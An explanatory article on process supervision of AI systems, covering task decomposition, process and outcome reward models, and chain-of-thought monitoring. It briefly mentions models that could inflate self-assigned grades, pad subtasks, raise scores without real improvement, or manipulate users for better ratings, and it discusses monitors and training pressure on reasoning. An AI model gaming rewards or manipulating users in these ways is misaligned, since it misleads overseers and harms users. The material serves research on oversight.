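# Process supervision of task decompositions and of written reasoning

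## What process supervision can grade: subtasks or reasoning text

Process supervision trains an AI system by giving feedback on its intermediate work on a task, whereas outcome supervision bases feedback only on the final result. A mathematics teacher uses process supervision when marking every line of a pupil's working instead of just the answer.

Researchers use the term "process supervision" for two practices. In decomposition supervision, a person or a program splits a task into smaller tasks, separate workers do them, and a grader judges the split, the answers to the smaller tasks and the way those answers are combined. In reasoning-text supervision, a single language model writes out its reasoning, and the grader judges that text step by step. Papers on language models now often use the term for the second practice. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), for example,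 describes process supervision as a learning signal at the level of intermediate reasoning steps. Ought, the research organisation behind *Factored Cognition*, includes both practices in one definition, under which process-based systems rest on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps".

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Once it has added "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. Each new token therefore depends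 on all the text before it, including what the model has just produced.

The text that enters this calculation is the model's context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, defines context as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. The newer Claude models accept up to a million tokens. If a developer sends a model two separate requests, or calls, each has its own context, and the second contains text from the first only if the developer copies it in.

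Two calls to the same model do share its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes probabilities and store what it learned in training. These weights change only during training. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context without changing them.

Chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before or while giving its answer. The text goes back into the context, so the model can use it as scratch paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that hard problems require this scratch paper. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed stack of layers from bottom to top, and a result can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the written text at some point.

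Some chains of thought are solution steps, which are part of the answer the reader asked for. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses school math problems for which the answer is the whole list of steps, with the number on the last line. Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they act or reply, write a chain of thought before a separate final answer. This text is private reasoning, where "private" means only that it isn't part of the answer. The developer can usually read it.

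Subtasks and reasoning text may both leave out part of how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual computation, and Korbak and colleagues treat chains of thought as not fully faithful.

### Training feedback and reward models

A model that has only learned to predict text is often a poor assistant, so developers train it further. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a common method in which people compare several responses to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then use its scores to adjust the main model's weights so that highly scored text becomes more likely, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The people who compare responses need only an opinion about the end result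 and don't have to know how to do the task.

A problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows how outcome and process grading differ. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. With x for the numerator, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. Suppose a model multiplies out wrongly, writes 5x = 6x − 7, and then makes a second mistake that brings it back to 14. An outcome grader gives full credit because 14 matches the answer key, while a process grader marks the faulty line. This solution would also count toward what Uesato and colleagues call trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that have at least one wrong step.

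An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that record whether the final answer was correct, and its score estimates the chance that a solution will reach a correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps, and its score after each step estimates the chance that everything up to that point is correct.

Many tasks, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer key. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of an AI adviser on business decisions. Under outcome-based training, the adviser learns from business returns, so training favours decisions that look good in hindsight. Under process-based training, it imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly using AI tools. A mixed design could imitate decisions that people chose in advance, but use an opaque predictor of long-term results to pick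 among those that look about equally good.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process and outcome supervision in terms of the rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_H for a piece of work with H steps. Process supervision reveals each reward as the work proceeds, while outcome supervision reveals only the total, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. These definitions don't specify what a step is, so it can be a line of text or a finished subtask.

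### One question, worked in one context and in separate calls

The choice between grading subtasks and grading reasoning text can matter a lot, as an example from an experiment on faithfulness shows. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) prints the results of two procedures in which a language model was asked "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" with the choices Yes and No.

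In a single-context record, the model receives the question with an instruction to break it into simpler questions and answer them as it goes. In one continuous stretch, it writes a question about when The Shins formed, the answer 1996, a question about when Paramore formed, and the answer 2004. It is then prompted for the most likely choice and picks Yes. Chains of thought are more often written as plain or numbered statements, without the simpler questions. In either format, the context holds the original question and everything written since.

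In the separate-calls record, the first call receives the original question and writes two subquestions. One call then receives only the subquestion about The Shins and returns 1996, and another receives only the subquestion about Paramore and returns 2004. The last call receives the original question, the choices, and both subquestions with their answers, and picks Yes.

Each of the two dates in the separate-calls record answers a subtask, a piece of the larger task that makes sense by itself and can go to a separate worker. "When was it formed?" would fail as a subtask, because nothing in a fresh context would show which band "it" refers to. The last call combines the subtask answers into an answer to the original question, a step called recomposition. Factored cognition is the idea that much hard thinking can be divided like this into small, mostly independent tasks. Ought calls a program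 that describes how to divide a task a "recipe".

The sentences giving the dates are the same, word for word, in both records. They arose under different conditions:

| Text in the record | What the context held in the single-context record | What the context held in the separate-calls record |
|---|---|---|
| "The Shins were formed in 1996." | The original question, both choices, and the subquestion about The Shins | The subquestion about The Shins |
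| "Paramore was formed in 2004." | All of that, the 1996 answer, and the subquestion about Paramore | The subquestion about Paramore |
| The choice of Yes | The original question, both choices, and everything written since | The original question, both choices, and the two subquestions with their answers |

Every call also received general instructions and some worked examples. A grader who sees only the sentence about The Shins cannot tell which procedure produced it. When the model wrote that sentence in the single context, its input already included the comparison with Paramore and the two possible answers, while the separate call's input included neither.

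A grader of the separate-calls record can mark the split, the sub-answers and the combination, and each can be wrong while the others are sound. The split would be at fault if the first call had produced subquestions about when each band released its first album, because two correct answers would not settle which band formed first. A sub-answer would be at fault if the Paramore call had returned 1994. The combination would be at fault if the final choice were No when the sub-answers were 1996 and 2004.

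In the single-context record, the grader marks reasoning steps, which are segments of text, often one line each. Someone must decide where each step begins and ends, so Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start each step on a new line. They had people label every step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for doubtful cases such as a step that is valid but a poor suggestion. With separate calls, the procedure already sets the boundaries, since each call has its own input and output.

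The choice of unit can change the mark a correct sentence gets. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution. They then labelled every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect, because each label records whether all the steps so far are right. If the model had given 1999 as the year The Shins were founded, this rule would label the later, true sentence about Paramore incorrect. A grader who marks subtasks would fail the call about The Shins but pass the one about Paramore.

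The single-context record also contains a decomposition, since the model wrote down its subquestions, and a grader could judge whether they were good. That would still be supervision of reasoning text, because the questions and answers are all steps in one text by one model.

### Supervising and monitoring

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prompted an existing model and studied what it wrote, without using either record to train it. A grade becomes supervision when training uses it to change a model's weights, whether that model did the work or is a reward model learning to grade it. Lightman and colleagues use "process supervision" only for training the reward model. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the reward model to pick the best of many attempts.

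Monitoring means reading a model's reasoning to detect problems without using the results as a training reward. Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious or potentially harmful cases. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents this as an alternative to watching only a model's actions and final outputs. An operator can monitor a system made of separate calls equally well by reading its log.

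If a monitor catches a wrong date for The Shins and withholds the answer, the user avoids a mistake, but the model is just as likely to write the wrong date the next time it is asked. If the same catch lowers the model's reward during training, the model becomes less likely to write that sentence, though the reason may be good or bad.

Ordinary training of reasoning models is a borderline case. It rewards only the final answer, but it still changes the chain of thought, because reasoning that tends to precede rewarded answers becomes more common. Korbak and colleagues reserve the term "direct supervision" for training aimed at the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter, make its steps valid, give it a certain style or keep offensive content out.

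Developers sometimes put training pressure on chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* covers such incidents at Anthropic. A developer may also read the reasoning, discover that a model is exploiting a flaw in a training task, and fix the task. This counts as monitoring because the text itself isn't rewarded, but Korbak and colleagues warn that doing this over many training runs might still indirectly put a kind of evolutionary pressure on what models write.

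## How a task decomposition is supervised

A decomposition procedure has three stages. It first splits a question q into subtasks q₁, q₂, …, qₖ. It then answers each subtask in a separate call, which gives a₁, a₂, …, aₖ. A final call reads the question, the subtasks and the sub-answers, and writes the overall answer a.

- Split: q → q₁, …, qₖ
- Answer: qᵢ → aᵢ, for each i from 1 to k
- Combine: q, (q₁, a₁), …, (qₖ, aₖ) → a

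The question about The Shins and Paramore had k = 2. A person, a model or a few lines of ordinary code can do the work at any stage.

A later subtask often depends on an earlier answer, so nobody can write the whole list in advance. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe a loop for this. The splitter reads q and any sub-answers so far, then either adds one more subtask or passes everything to the final call. A subtask that is still too hard can go through the same stages, so the record of the work becomes a tree. The calls at its tips, called leaves, answer their subtasks directly.

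Ought gives an example of a fixed procedure, a literature review for someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them:

1. Clarify the question: which kind of iron, which supplements, which benefits, and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. For each paper, ask whether it addresses the question in a similar population, whether it is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough.
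4. Discard every paper that fails any of these tests.
5. Summarise what the remaining papers show. If none remain, loosen the question and search again.

Ought concedes that this process is far from great, but it breaks one hard question into many easy ones. If the search returns 40 papers, step 3 produces 120 small questions, and a person can check each answer against a single paper.

### What the supervisor sees at each stage

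Feedback on any stage can take three forms. In a demonstration, a person does the step and the model learns to imitate it. In a rating, a person scores one attempt. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two attempts. For the iron question, the possibilities look like this:

| Stage | What the supervisor reads | A possible demonstration | A possible rating or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
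| Split | q and the list q₁, …, qₖ | Write the questions to ask about each paper | Pick the better of two lists of questions |
| Answer | qᵢ, the paper that came with it, and aᵢ | Read one paper and record whether it is a randomised trial | Score the answer from 1 to 7 |
| Combine | q, all the subtasks and sub-answers, and a | Write the summary from the papers that passed | Pick the summary that better fits the sub-answers |

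A decomposition is faulty if correct answers to all its sub-questions would still not answer the original question, for instance because no sub-question covers who took part in each study. A decomposition can be hard to grade in advance, because one that looks sensible may still include subtasks that the model does badly.

Grading a sub-answer is usually quicker, since the supervisor doesn't need to know that the question was about iron. At the last stage, the supervisor takes the sub-answers as given and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. Models can fail at this stage too. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 measurement by Press and colleagues on questions for which a model could answer every subquestion correctly. The model still got about 40% of the full questions wrong.

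Few systems collect feedback in every cell of the table. The three best-known early ones each concentrated on a different part.

### Amplification: demonstrating the split and the combination

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted a way to train models on tasks too large for a person to judge. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A person can't reliably say which design is better, and waiting to see how each works out would take a decade. But the person can break the question into questions about cost, usefulness and risk, and decide how to weigh the answers.

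In iterated amplification, a human expert H splits the question, copies of a model X answer the subquestions, and H combines the results. X then trains to predict H's combined answer from the question alone. At first X answers at random, so H can handle only questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can do the easy questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. The method works as long as H with several copies of X does at least a little better than one copy alone.

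H gives feedback by demonstrating how to split a task and combine the sub-answers. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate those choices and generates the training data in H's place. Nobody grades X's sub-answers directly.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks with known answers. In one, the goal is to find where a given item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied some number of times, up to 63. H splits the problem by halving the number of shuffles. For six shuffles, H asks where the item is after three, and then where an item in that position goes after three more. H can't write the second subquestion until the first is answered.

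X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed far less expert input, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert depending on the task, compared with tens of millions of labelled examples for the directly trained model.

The expert in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm, so Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems. Training discards the tree of subtasks and the finished model answers in a single pass, so users have no subtasks to inspect. The model may also have learned a quite different way of reaching the same answers.

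### Book summaries: grading the work on each subtask

Wu and colleagues, at OpenAI, moved from artificial puzzles to novels, which averaged over 100,000 words. Their GPT-3 family models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ordinary code cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. The code then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and the process repeated until there was one summary of the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages to summarise at the lowest level and 20 tasks at the next. For each task, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level so that it could follow the story.

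With the split fixed, labelers gave feedback only on individual summaries. They first wrote summaries that the model learned to imitate. They then compared pairs of model-written summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, but the researchers used these ratings only to measure quality.

Each summary was rewarded only for its own quality, so the reward for a summary of chapter 3 did not depend on how well the summary of the whole book turned out. Labelers judged each summary against the text the model had received as input for it. Near the top of the tree, this text was a set of model-written summaries, so a labeler could grade the summary of a book without having read the book.

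Decomposing the task made each label much faster to produce. A labeler took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. For a leaf task, reading took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary 4 minutes and comparing two summaries 1.5 minutes.

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the models had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's average was well below the human average.

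Summaries of whole books scored lower than the individual summaries in the tree. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized this as a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeler with the same passage could easily have accepted the mistake, and the model would then have treated it as part of the plot in every later call.

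Training on the upper levels also helped less than the researchers had hoped. A model trained on only the first 10 to 13 leaves of each book and the one summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than an earlier one of the same size, and the researchers couldn't establish why. One possible cause was poor input, since labelers agreed with each other less when they worked from less coherent summaries.

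The tree makes errors easier to find because someone who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it, level by level, to the original passage.

### Iterated Decomposition: repairing the recipe

Reppert and colleagues at Ought used feedback to improve the procedure. "Supervision" here means checking the outputs or behaviour of individual steps. They mostly applied what they learned to rewriting the program that called the models, and changed the models' weights very little, so this is supervision in a looser sense than training.

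The developer starts with the simplest split of the task that might work and runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer opens a record of every call, finds the subtask that failed, and either splits it further or changes its instructions, then runs the examples again.

One task was to read a report of a medical trial and say whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. In the original procedure, one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it. This procedure was right about whether there was a placebo 71% of the time, but it described the placebo correctly in only 25% of cases.

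The records showed that all 14 trials the procedure misclassified had used a placebo, and that the selection step had missed the clearest passage about it each time. The developers wrote a new recipe that asked about the placebo one paragraph at a time and combined the answers. In a separate branch, based on how the developers themselves read such papers, the model listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. Accuracy on whether there was a placebo rose to 98%. A similar change to how the program chose paragraphs for the description raised the description score to 65%.

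A second look at the records showed that the paragraph questions had produced nearly all of the improvement on the yes-or-no question, which the final score alone wouldn't have revealed. The branch that copied the developers' own reasoning had contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, and returned "unclear".

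The same method raised accuracy in assessing how well participants had kept to their treatment from 53% to 70%. The resulting recipe also worked in another field, scoring 69% on questions about natural language processing papers, compared with 38% for the original procedure.

The test of placebo descriptions had only 20 cases, so the rise from 25% to 65% means 13 correct answers instead of 5. A simple keyword search also scored 94% at identifying whether there was a placebo, though only 10% at identifying what it was. The splits mostly helped a 2022 model that could take in about 4,000 tokens, too few for many papers, whereas some current models accept a million. The size of the gains may therefore be a poor guide to how much newer models would benefit. Tracing a wrong answer to the step that caused it doesn't depend on the token limit.

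The developers also knew the right answer to every test question. Reppert and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a supervisor can judge the process only by its logic and consistency.

### How errors add up across subtasks

A procedure with many subtasks can fail in many places. If a task has 100 subtasks that must all be right, and each independently fails 1% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

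Repeating each subtask can prevent many of these failures. If three calls attempt each subtask and the program takes the majority answer, the subtask fails only when at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%, but requires three times as many calls.

The vote has to be on the subtasks. If the program instead ran the whole task three times and required two of the three final answers to be right, the chance of success would fall to about 30%, because each complete run has only a 37% chance of being right.

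Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of 2025 that wrote out the whole solution in one go usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

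Meyerson and colleagues gave every move its own call. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, a required lead of d votes selects the right one with probability

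1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

Suppose each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, which is roughly the rate the researchers measured. A lead of two votes brings the error down to about one in a million per move, which gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake. A lead of three brings the error down to about one in a billion per move and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. In the experiment, a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini, made every move correctly.

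The subtasks had to be tiny for this to be affordable. If each move is right 99% of the time and one call has to make 1,000 moves, the call gets every move right about once in 23,000 attempts. According to the paper's formulas, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

This arithmetic assumes that repeated attempts fail independently. Attempts by the same model at the same subtask often don't, since whatever misled the model once may mislead it again. In the task with 100 subtasks, suppose each subtask has a 1% chance of being one the model always gets wrong, and the model always gets the rest right. A single attempt still fails 1% of the time on average, but the three attempts always agree, so voting changes nothing and the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. If that chance is only 0.1% and other failures are independent, a majority vote of three makes the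 whole task succeed about 88% of the time instead of 97%, and more votes could never raise this above about 90%.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for such shared errors. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never failed on the same move in both runs. But one move in the full puzzle, move 10,241, was very hard and took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model repeatedly mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk. It then put disk 13 on that peg, although disk 2 was on top.

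To reduce repeated errors, the program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were suspect because about 10% of those over roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Discarding suspect answers hardly changed the average error rate, because there were so few of them, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which mattered more.

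The experiment is strong evidence that very long procedures can run without error, but it provides little evidence about how to choose a procedure. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the split into single moves and the strategy, and no model learned from the votes. They also acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle. Votes were easy to count because two answers had to match exactly. In the iron review, a program could count votes on whether a paper reports a randomised trial, but two good summaries of the evidence would rarely match word for word. Voting can make answers more reliable, but it does not improve a bad list of questions.

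### When the model makes the split

A designer can write a good list of subtasks for a process that people already understand. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, gives the example of software development, where a fixed sequence runs from design through coding to review and testing. Its main criticism of such lists is that they are rigid. The iron recipe, for example, accepts only randomised trials and meta-analyses of them, which is a mistake if the person asking is worried about a side effect too rare for trials to detect.

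The system can instead choose the subtasks when it sees the question. In Ought's words, "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." A person can therefore supervise a decomposition like any other subtask, by demonstrating it, rating it or comparing two attempts at it.

Meyerson and colleagues tried a version of this on the multiplication of large numbers. Some model calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. The program repeated this up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a fairly easy test, because there are well-known ways to break up arithmetic problems.

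Researchers in 2026 have used feedback on subtasks in training, with methods that differ in how much freedom they give the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) gives each task a fixed list of named subtasks, with weights that add up to one. After an attempt, the model grades its own work on each subtask from 1 to 5 and marks the turn at which that subtask succeeded or failed. To discourage the model from learning to inflate its grades, the method uses them only to divide up the reward for the whole attempt, so high grades don't increase the total. This mixes outcome and process supervision, because the result determines the size of the reward and the grades determine which parts of the work receive it.

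*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) lets the model choose its subtasks and rewards that choice separately, on the argument that a reward for solving subtasks doesn't measure whether they were the right ones to create. Before a subtask begins, the model call that delegates it writes a short list of weighted success criteria, so the model can't fit the criteria to the subtask's output. However, the same model writes the criteria and does the work, so training both on the final result could raise the scores without any real improvement. An outside judge therefore gives feedback on how well the model writes criteria, while the subtasks are scored against the criteria.

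The separate reward for the split helped when subtasks depended on one another, for example when one needed another's result or several shared the same data. It added little when subtasks were nearly independent.

*Explorer-Zero* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that invents practice tasks by working with apps and declares each task's subtasks. Rewarding the declared subtasks brought little consistent benefit on simple tasks but led to much higher success on the most complex ones. The largest gains were on Todoist and Splitwise, the only apps that appeared exclusively in tasks involving several apps.

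The model didn't pad its work with pointless subtasks, though a reward for declaring subtasks could have encouraged this. The records were about as long as those from training without the reward, the model made fewer requests to the apps on average, and a larger share of those requests contributed to the final task.

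## How written reasoning is supervised

Before anyone can grade reasoning that one model writes in a single context, someone has to cut it into steps. The usual way to build and use a process reward model (PRM) is as follows:

1. Sample a solution to a problem from one model, called the generator.
2. Cut the solution into steps at its line breaks.
3. Have people or another model mark the first step that contains a mistake.
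4. Train the PRM to predict these labels.
5. Use the PRM's scores to choose among new solutions, or as a reward for training the generator.

Line breaks are a convenient way to divide written reasoning into steps, but a line can contain one multiplication or half an argument. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's reasoning at blank lines.

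The labels also depend on what counts as a mistake. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a reference solution and told them to look for a step that gives incorrect information, or one that the model would have to undo before it could reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues showed labelers only the correct final answer, since a full solution might have biased them toward one route. Their labelers mostly stopped at the first bad step, after which it is often unclear what "correct" means, because a later step can follow logically from a false one.

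The PRM is usually a language model with a small addition that outputs, after each step, the probability that the step is correct.

### Turning step scores into one score

To compare two solutions, a developer needs one number for each. Lightman and colleagues used the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated as a product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here T is the number of steps and p_t is the PRM's probability that step t is correct. If a solution has four steps with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, its score is about 0.37. The first mistake is most likely to be in step four. The probability of that is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 0.55, compared with about 0.08 for the first three steps combined.

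Multiplying the step probabilities penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but forty such steps give 0.45. An alternative is to score a solution by its lowest step probability, which would be 0.40 in the four-step example. Lightman and colleagues found that the choice made little difference on their test, where the product led to 78.2% correct answers and the minimum to 77.6%.

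A single score can be a poor guide to correctness on harder problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared product scores with the correctness of final answers. The two matched reasonably well on a standard test set, but many correct solutions to more difficult competition problems got low scores.

The simplest use of these scores is best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N solutions to a problem and the program returns the one with the highest score.

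### Two early experiments

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version of their model learned to imitate human-written solutions, which is process supervision because the training text includes every step. Another version wrote its own solutions and trained on those that ended in the right number. Imitation is still common. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) describes chains of thought as widely used training data.

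The two versions got about the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% with imitation and 23.5% with final-answer training. Trace error, or faulty steps behind a right answer, differed much more: 11.4% with imitation and 19.8% with final-answer training. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The figures are 4.8% and 7.9% if only mistakes marked by both raters are counted, and 18.0% and 31.7% if mistakes marked by either rater are counted.

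In one example of such an error, the problem says that Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day, and asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on final answers correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12. Because the answer is right, this training would have rewarded the whole solution, including the two nonsensical statements.

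Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model (ORM) using only outcome labels. To their surprise, its predictions after each step agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the final answer and checking it.

This made the ORM useful for finding good reasoning. Using it to choose among the imitation model's solutions cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% achieved with a PRM. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer. In other domains, a bad step can improve the measured outcome. For example, a model may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

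In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed with a stronger model and harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, had about 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, compared with the 9,856 step labels Uesato and colleagues had used to train their PRM. The researchers mostly showed people "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

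The test used 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The generator, which was not trained with reinforcement learning, wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the PRM chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It clearly beat both the ORM and a majority vote among the solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

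The ORM and PRM had learned from different solutions, so comparing them didn't isolate the effect of the type of feedback. The researchers therefore used the large PRM in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Step labels still worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. They reason that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so learning that a solution failed reveals little, whereas a step label shows where it failed. They think Uesato and colleagues saw similar final-answer results from both methods because that study used so few step labels.

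These scores are now out of date. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning on final answers took models from poor results to near-perfect ones within a year on much harder competitions, such as the American invitational exam AIME. Neither early experiment tested a reasoning model of that kind. The distinction those experiments drew between a right answer and sound steps still matters, but researchers now label steps in other ways.

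### How models make step labels

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so most recent methods use models to label steps. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularized a method based on rollouts, in which a model completes a partial solution several times. If many attempts reach the known answer, the last step of the partial solution gets a good label.

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, ran eight rollouts from each step. If six of the eight reached the right answer, the step's "soft" label would be 0.75 and its "hard" label would be "correct", since one success was enough. If all eight failed, the researchers labelled the step incorrect and discarded everything after it.

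Running rollouts from every step requires a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that reduces it. The program first runs rollouts from the middle of a failed solution. If they succeed, it looks for the first mistake in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. For a 16-step solution, this means testing about four steps instead of 16.

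Rollouts measure whether a model can still reach the answer after a step, not whether the step is correct. In the earlier fraction problem, the model wrote 5x = 6x − 7 instead of 5x = 6x − 14. A model continuing from that line might check its result, notice the mistake and arrive at 14, and the faulty line would then get a good label. On hard problems, a correct step can get a bad label because the model can't finish the solution.

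Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. Some papers use "PRM" for both, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from rollouts, a large language model acting as a judge, or people (PRM800K). In the first of two tests, each PRM had to find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there was none. The score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a PRM can't do well by approving everything. In the second test, each PRM chose one of eight solutions and was scored only on whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct.

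| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding the first mistake (average F1) | Correct answers when choosing one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels was clearly the best for finding mistakes, with less than a third of the data, but the worst for choosing answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote did better than all three PRMs, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that generators often reach right answers through flawed steps. A PRM that overlooks those flaws is not penalized when only the answer is scored. Best-of-N results can therefore make a PRM look better at checking reasoning than it is.

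*Math-Shepherd* reports that rollout labels correlate strongly with human labels, while *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that they correlate poorly, regardless of the number of rollouts or the model's capability. Problem difficulty may explain part of this conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rollout labels did better than human labels on grade-school problems (an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2) but much worse on olympiad-level problems (19.8 against 44.3).

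One remedy is to keep only solutions on which rollouts and a model judge agree. Zhang and colleagues discarded about 60% of their data this way, and the resulting PRM found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same filter to reasoning about software tests. It discards a whole solution if the two disagree on any step, leaving 69,400 of 165,700 step labels.

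Other methods don't use an answer key. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

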